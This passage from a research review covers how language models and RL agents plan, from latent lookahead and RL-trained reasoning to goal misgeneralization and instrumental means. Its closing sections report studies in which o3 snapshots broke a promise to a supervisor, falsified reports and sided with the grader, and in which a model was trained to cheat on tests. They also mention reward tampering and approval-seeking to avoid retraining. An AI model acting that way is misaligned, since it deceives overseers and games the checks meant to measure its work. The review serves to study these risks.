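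Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of such readable information, which is a much weaker requirement than Hanna and Ameisen's. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, its future output is perfectly predictable even though it needs no plan. Similarly, if a prompt asks for a paragraph about monster trucks, the model can represent that topic without working out what to write about it. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, text generated from the activations barely resembled the next paragraph until the model reached the paragraph break. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the model is rather short-sighted.

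Hanna and Ameisen tested a similar claim directly. They prompted models to add one sentence to a story, introducing a new animal. From the end of the prompt, a probe could predict the animal fairly well in some models, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama 3 8B. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one. The words before the animal also weren't specific to it. For example, "a small, curious" could as easily have led to "mouse" as to "fox." *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes positions in couplets where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where swapping the activations changes it.

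### The star-graph failure

Earlier work argued that next-token training could prevent a model from learning to plan. People had long worried that small errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, pointed out that this worry is about carrying out a plan, and that a model might fail to learn the right first step at all.

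Their example is a star-shaped graph, with several separate arms leading out from one centre. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then the start and the goal. Suppose the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8, and the model has to get from 7 to 8. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Only the choice between 3 and 5 requires looking ahead. Working backward from 8 to 1 to 5 makes that choice easy.

During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, a practice called teacher forcing. Once it sees 5, it can find 1 by looking up the connection that starts with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The model quickly learns to use the cheat to predict every token except the first step. To learn that step, it would have to discover the whole backward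 search from one right-or-wrong signal. If each of five stages could use any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to try, and getting one stage wrong would usually give the wrong answer.

The experimental results matched this prediction. With 200,000 training examples, transformers and a recurrent-style network called Mamba fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they chose the correct arm at about the rate of chance, 1/d for d arms. When the researchers started a model on a random arm, it nearly always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the goal was there.

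Two changes to training helped. The first was to write the path backward, from goal to start, which made every step a simple lookup, and even networks trained from scratch learned the task. The second was to replace the correct earlier tokens with placeholders, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. This was too hard for most models on most graphs, but the models that succeeded learned the tokens nearest the goal first, as if they were tracing the path backward. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the original failure to optimisation, since a transformer can represent the solution and can learn it under a different objective.

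Later work has explained why training a model to predict several tokens at once helps it plan. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, proved that this training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then trace the path back. Multi-token training also beat next-token training on number puzzles and logic problems. However, it may make models worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives of this kind had this effect in models trained on stories, and proposed training a network to predict its own next internal state instead.

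The failure of next-token training on the star graph therefore doesn't show that such training can never produce planning. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on path-finding carried information about distant tokens before they began to answer, whether they were trained to predict one token at a time or several. Networks trained on sentences from an artificial grammar mostly carried information about the next few tokens. How far ahead a network plans seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the training objective.

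Teacher forcing may still help explain why latent planning is so limited in the Qwen-3 models. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, the correct "an" appears in the text anyway, which makes "accountant" easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output would create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, but they didn't isolate which part of the additional training was responsible.

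## Planning written out as reasoning

The latent planning that researchers have found in open language models reaches only a few words ahead. A model can plan much further if it writes its steps down, because everything it writes becomes input for what it writes next. Its number of layers then no longer limits how many steps it can work through. Early models wrote out their reasoning mostly when prompted to. Companies now train models to do so at length by rewarding correct final answers.

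### Rewarding only the answer

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek began with a base model, one that had only learned to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required place, whatever its content. DeepSeek did not give the model worked solutions or grade its reasoning steps at this stage.

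The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Training then made attempt i more or less likely according to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where rᵢ is that attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Every token in an attempt gets the same Aᵢ. Suppose four attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. Each right attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose also that the model stopped to check its work in six attempts, three of them right, while only one of the other ten was right. Checking gets 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5 in total, and going straight on gets about −3.5. The model will check more often in future, though nobody rewarded checking.

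Temporal-difference learning passes credit back one link at a time, whereas this method credits the whole attempt at once, including useless remarks. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful steps from the rest. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Training also can't strengthen a kind of step that never appears in any attempt.

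On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and it began to reconsider its own steps. DeepSeek called one such passage, which starts "Wait, wait. Wait.", an "aha moment". Some of the growth came after the researchers doubled the maximum answer length late in training, when both length and accuracy jumped. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that even before this training, the base model wrote "Aha" and "wait" when it answered mathematics questions, and that more self-reflection after training did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

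### Two models and a number game

If reward can only strengthen steps that a model already takes, two models might respond very differently to the same training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found such a pair using Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target.

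In one example, the player must combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. A player working forward might start with 30 + 4 = 34, but 34 can't be combined with the remaining 25 and 3 to make 32, so the player has to go back. Starting with 30 − 25 = 5 works, because 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 × 4 = 32.

A player working backward starts from 32. Only 4 of the four numbers divides 32, so 32 could be 8 × 4. The player then has to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. Since 8 = 5 + 3, the next step is to make 5 from 25 and 30, and 30 − 25 does that. This is means-ends analysis, with 8 and then 5 as subgoals. It can also fail. A player who begins with 32 = 28 + 4 has to make 28 using all three of the other numbers, which is impossible.

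Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models with 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen's improvement began around step 30, when its answers suddenly became longer.

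The researchers used another language model to count four behaviours in the answers:

- verification, which means checking a result against what the problem requires;
- backtracking, which means abandoning an approach that has failed;
- subgoal setting, which means choosing an intermediate result to aim for;
- backward chaining, which means reasoning from the target to the starting numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which rarely backtracked. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers primed Llama by first training it on about 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote under instructions to use only certain behaviours. Then they repeated the reinforcement learning.

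| Text used for priming | Llama after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| All four behaviours | about as good as Qwen, or better |
| Backtracking, alone or with one other behaviour | large improvement |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong solutions | same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or filler of the same length | about 30–35% |

The filler result rules out the explanation that Llama only needed to learn to write more. The result with wrong solutions is more surprising, but a failed attempt can still show how to notice a dead end and try something else. The model could then learn from the later rewards which attempts work. Every successful set included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other three behaviours would have been enough without it.

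In the model primed with all four behaviours, training increased backtracking and verification but reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. Each of the last two persisted when the priming text paired it only with backtracking. So reward on this game favoured trying combinations and checking them over working out what the target required. Trying and checking may be enough for problems with only three or four numbers, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours.

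These traces fit the three-part definition of planning better than anything found in couplets. The model writes a possible sequence, works out its result and drops it if the result is wrong. But the written evidence can disappear while the search continues. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its failures ("8\*35 is 280 which is too high") and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked.

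Priming had used solutions to the same game, so the researchers also tried more general text. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama went on to match Qwen when the pages contained the four behaviours, but improved little when they contained few of them.

### New strategies or old ones

This leaves open whether rewarding answers ever creates a strategy or only selects among those a model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for selection. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success is

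1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is nearly certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages only 50% because it never solves the second problem.

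Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. Trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's successful answers to 25 very hard problems and found valid reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

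They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, and took this to mean that the base model already contained them. This is weaker evidence, because the check used two problems and measured perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a solution. A step with a probability of one in a million could be the only new idea in a 1,000-token solution, yet it would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

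Newer work suggests that the answer depends on which problems a model trains on. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model had never solved became solvable during ordinary training. The base model might already have been able to solve a few of these occasionally, since a problem with a 0.2% success rate has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. That possibility explains a second experiment less well. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's.

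Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to reconcile the two sides. In their experiments, training on a mixture mostly improved performance on easy problems. Training on hard problems did more to extend the model's range, but made it forget easy ones if it went on for long. This forgetting can hide the gains in mathematics, where base models already do well, but there is less to forget on unfamiliar tasks. They saw the same pattern in a small image classifier, where they could control how rare each class was in the first stage of training. Rewarding the classifier on rare classes improved pass@k at first, then lowered it as performance on the common classes got worse.

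Researchers who looked inside the networks also disagree. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted reasoning mistakes in problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes did about equally well at 13 points during training, so the model's internal representation of mistakes had not become clearer. But the model's accuracy rose by only about three percentage points, to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The share of problems it solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had seen that share fall. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The study describes them as apparently built from scratch, though they may have existed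 earlier in a form too weak to detect.

The origin of the word "wait" is easier to trace. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of them still almost never wrote it. One improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, though its base model scored poorly partly because of the prompt format. Of 14 models trained on written reasoning, 13 picked up the word. Reinforcement learning more than doubled its frequency in OLMo-3, which already used it. Training text seems to supply the habit of writing "wait", and reward can then make it more frequent, but a model can also improve greatly without it.

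A strategy learned in training may not carry over to new problems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes a model that learned to derive answers to one kind of string puzzle but went back to listing possibilities on unfamiliar kinds. Adding a related set of puzzles to the training got the model to derive answers again.

Most of this evidence suggests that selection is the main effect, though training also extends a model's ability somewhat when it includes problems at the edge of that ability. Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a new solution, because a solution can combine familiar steps in an order the model would almost never have produced before training.

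### Written steps and spoken ones

Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems, as Anderson's Tower of Hanoi player did. Transcribing and labelling the recordings takes so much work that most studies have been small. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps and recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, a game much like Countdown.

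*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) directly compares reasoning in people and models. It found every element of the human reasoning in the models' traces too, usually more often and more densely packed. The exceptions were awareness of the context and of oneself, which people showed more. In one example, a person reasoned about a problem from their own feelings, while the model reached the same diagnosis step by step, like an outside observer. The models' traces may be denser partly because people tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid when they talk.

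Models also write differently when they reason than when they answer. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in reasoning traces but only 5.4% of those in final answers. The traces are closer to thinking aloud than the answers, which resemble textbook solutions.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, labelled 1,260 traces from five models in much finer detail, but had no human traces for comparison. Models trained to reason checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and the final answer about six times. Earlier studies had looked mostly at checks of the final answer, which usually just repeat it. Checks of intermediate steps were more useful, since the corrected steps were more often right than the steps they replaced and more likely to lead to the correct answer. Most wrong steps did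 not contribute to the final answer.

A model's written reasoning feeds into the rest of its computation, whereas a person's speech reports on thinking that would mostly go on without it. Even so, the text may not be a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Lee and colleagues found that the steps which causally influenced one another inside a model did not match the logical links in its text. Models can also do work that they don't write down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without written steps.

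### How well current models plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that language models can now solve formal planning problems reliably. Until recently, most studies had concluded that models could not. The researchers generated 360 new problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and Sokoban. Each model received a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal, and had to write a complete plan without using tools. A separate program checked every plan. The researchers also tested versions of the problems in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names.

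| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a search program | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and had 30 minutes per problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on problems with normal names and nearly matched it when the names were random. Gemini could recognise four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. On the four it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random names, compared with 141 with normal ones, so it can't have relied much on familiar words. Several of the language models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

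A long plan doesn't always require much search. In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement, which always works but wastes moves. The language models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and the search program Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The search program typically needs only seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of chips. The comparison accepted any valid plan, and search programs are still much better at finding the shortest one.

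Small models are more uneven. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning were better at predicting single steps, that is, whether an action is possible and what state it leads to. They were hardly better at judging whether a state can be reached at all, or at finding landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan and are therefore natural subgoals. Giving the models files in which to track explored states and dead ends generally didn't help. It is unknown whether the largest models have the same weakness, but their results on complete plans suggest that it is much smaller if they have it.

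Unlike formal puzzles, real work rarely comes with every rule stated in advance. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer, mostly software-related tasks by a "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

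The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

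A model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily plan 27 hours of work before it starts. Like a programmer, it can run the code after every change and use the result to decide what to do next. Models do worse where such feedback is missing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

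The kind of training that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also harder to use on long tasks, because one reward at the end of thousands of steps gives little information about which steps helped. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers increasingly respond by rewarding intermediate steps as well.

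## When a means comes to be sought for itself

Rewarding intermediate steps helps an agent learn a long task, but the agent may keep seeking those steps after they stop being useful. Conditioned reinforcement can have the same effect even when no designer rewards those steps.

Suppose someone leaves the box open, so the robot can reach straight in for the food without the key. A planner that sees the open lid ignores the string. A robot that has stored a value for each step still pulls the string, picks up the key, takes it to the box and finds food. The key's value eventually fell when the food spoiled, but here it never falls, because the detour still ends in food. Reaching straight in is worth 1 and pulling the string only 0.81, but the robot has no stored value for reaching in until it tries. With α = 0.5, that value would rise to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, so the robot would have to reach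 in three times by chance before it preferred that to pulling the string.

The robot might also plan, but with the key itself as its goal. One could test this by breaking the string and putting the key on a shelf. A robot that plans to get keys would look for a way up to the shelf, while a robot that relies on values stored for the old steps would have nothing to guide it there.

### Tokens and coins

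In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees at Yale would work for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes in a slot machine. According to Brosnan and de Waal (2005), Wolfe's study and others show that chimpanzees respond to such tokens much as they do to food. This is conditioned reinforcement, but the choices of Wolfe's chimpanzees also depended on their needs. When tokens of one colour bought food and tokens of another bought water, hungry chimpanzees mostly chose the food tokens and thirsty ones the water tokens. A single stored value for each token can't explain this, but a separate value for each token in each state of need could.

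Stored value better explains a result from Brosnan and de Waal. They gave chimpanzees two kinds of token, one exchangeable for a better food and the other for a worse food. The chimpanzees had to hand over the token that matched the food on offer, but they favoured the more valuable token whichever food was available.

A 1947 article in Natural History describes a monkey called Trader who would not eat bread but still occasionally brought in the green chips that bought it. He sometimes offered yellow chips too, which bought nothing, usually after he had eaten a lot of his favourite food. Stored value might explain why he brought in the green chips, but it hardly explains the yellow ones, unless he confused them with the others or simply liked trading.

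Raccoons are the best-known example of animals holding on to coins they were trained to deposit. Keller and Marian Breland, former associates of Skinner's who trained animals for commercial displays, described them in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). A raccoon had to put coins in a container to earn food. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but then rubbed it against the inside of the container, pulled it back out and clutched it before letting go. With two coins, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes. The rubbing got worse over time, even though it only delayed the food.

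Stored value explains part of this. In the chaining model of Enquist and colleagues, if food is worth 1 and each idle step subtracts 0.1, letting go of the coin is worth 1 and holding it a moment longer is worth nearly 0.9. With values this close, a learner may often hold on at first, but practice should gradually favour letting go. The raccoon instead increasingly held on. Breland and Breland concluded that learned behaviour had drifted towards instinct, since raccoons also rub and dip their food. In 1978 Robert Boakes and colleagues reported that rats also held on to and chewed ball bearings that they had to give up for food. The most likely explanation is that an object that signals food comes to trigger feeding behaviour, a process that involves neither planning nor chaining.

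### Motives that outlive their origin

Gordon Allport, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in 1937 that much adult motivation begins as a means and then becomes independent of its origin. He called this functional autonomy. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living still longs for it after becoming a rich banker. A miser who learned thrift in poverty goes on saving when he has plenty.

Critics objected that Allport had named the change without explaining it. Most means never become ends, and he gave no good rule for telling which will. Other motives may also have replaced the old one. The banker might miss the company or the pride of doing difficult work, in which case the sea is still a means. A miser's thrift also keeps benefiting him in some way, much as the key keeps leading to food when the box is open. These objections don't concern planning, since the banker could plan a voyage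 in detail wherever his wish to make it came from.

### Keys without chests

Artificial agents can also keep collecting a means they don't need. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open a chest, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest.

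With k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. An extra key lets it open another chest only if k is less than c. In training, every key was worth collecting, so the agent had no reason to learn when to stop collecting them.

Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's learned "behavioral objective" as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. Learning to value keys is enough to explain this behaviour. The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. That looks more like a response to the sight of a key than a plan. But behaviour alone can't rule out that the agent was planning to reach keys with a poor model of the maze.

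Later experiments showed that such mistakes depend on which goals require different behavior in the training levels. In the video game CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the right end of the level, and agents learn to run to the end instead of looking for the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated this result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When they scattered the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

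*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisited the mazes with keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for themselves acts much like one that values only chests, because it still ends up opening chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it takes long detours for keys that the other agent would not take. In the study's grid worlds, ordinary training on mostly ambiguous levels produced mistaken goals. Training that focused on levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result did better, though it did not always find the best policy.

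### A goal inside the network

An agent could also plan towards the wrong goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training, itself a search for good weights, might produce a network that also runs a search. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser searches possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. Because training selects the network by reward, this internal objective can differ from the reward as long as both favour the same actions in training. In the training mazes, a search for the quickest way to the next key would have earned plenty of reward.

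Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour search partly because a compact search procedure can replace a huge number of stored responses and still work in new situations. But stored responses are quicker to use, and a network can behave competently without any single objective. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action. On his account, this need not make reward, or anything else, the network's goal.

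The Sokoban network searches, though researchers found no separate score that it optimises for. Nobody has shown that the keys-and-chests agent searched.

### Means that suit many goals

Steve Omohundro in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that planners with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources, continued operation and protection of their present goals. Suppose a room contains four foods, three in boxes that one key opens and the fourth in an open dish. If a planner wants only one of the foods, it will fetch the key for three of the four possible choices. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible reward functions tends to keep more options open.

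A planner that wants the food in the dish still ignores the key, but an agent that relies on stored values may fetch it anyway. If the agent has trained equally on all four foods, and its values don't distinguish between them, holding the key will be worth about 0.75 even when the food it wants is in the dish. Stored value is therefore especially likely to attach to means that serve many goals, such as money for humans. The shared-means argument doesn't depend on agents valuing means in this way, but such values would make the means harder to give up.

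The argument has limits even for planners. Training doesn't pick goals at random, so a result about most possible goals may not apply to the ones that agents learn. A means must also be worth the time and effort it takes, and a short task may leave no time to acquire more resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow worked out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would favour. He found that such an agent would tend to preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep later choices open, but he found no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. All of these results concern what a planner would have reason to do, and they are not evidence that any trained network plans.

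### Siding with the grader

When language models learn from reward, a program or another model usually grades their answers. Developers want good work and use the grade to measure it, but a model might learn to aim for the grade itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed about their grader.

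Researchers generated thousands of memos, articles and other documents, then trained two copies of the same model to predict the text. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred loops in computer code and users preferred a more compact style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy writes in the style its own documents say the grader prefers, both are siding with the grader against users. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties would want the same thing.

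Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models that they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They also examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, on average across 14 coding tests. How the model sided in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

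In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | Early snapshot broke its promise | Late snapshot broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
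| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In log odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late snapshot had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The same two snapshots showed a similar pattern in a test that gave them an incentive to falsify reports. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a comparable effect on its code style, with the average shift towards the grader's preference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

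This is close to an outcome devaluation test. The documents changed what the model believed about reward without rewarding it for keeping or breaking promises, so a fixed stored value for promise-breaking can't explain the result. The late snapshot's choice depended on what it believed the grader wanted. This doesn't establish planning, because a model could follow a rule such as "do what the grader likes" without comparing possible sequences of actions. In one transcript, the model predicts that an honest refusal would fail the grader's tests and then decides to break its promise, but Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked their transcripts.

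The experiment also does not show that approval has become an end in itself. The measure would give the same result if the model sought approval only to avoid retraining, for example. To check, researchers could use a version of the open-box test in which they convince the model that the grader's approval no longer affects anything else. If approval was only a means, the model should stop pursuing it.

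The finding may not hold for every model. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. One small replication can't show whether the difference comes from the models, their training or the test.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

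The CoinRun agent learned to look for coins when they were scattered during training. But variety may also favour a model that chooses its actions according to what the grader will reward, since this helps in almost every task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

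Training across many environments can favor pleasing graders over tricks that work in only one. As a rough calculation, suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all of them. If the attempts are split evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets just 10. But if a tenth of what the model learns about pleasing graders carries over from one environment to another, that strategy gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.1 × 990 = 109 attempts in each environment.

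An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion, but only by assuming that reward-seeking gives the model an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills. It also assumed that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the model does think about reward, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". For example, a reward-seeking model still needs coding skills to score well on a coding task.

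Van der Weij's framework describes how traits spread, so its prediction isn't evidence of stored value or planning. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments. Planning does too. Another commenter distinguished foresight from reward-seeking, since an agent could stumble on a way to tamper with its own reward, get reinforced for it and do it more often without ever foreseeing where that would lead.
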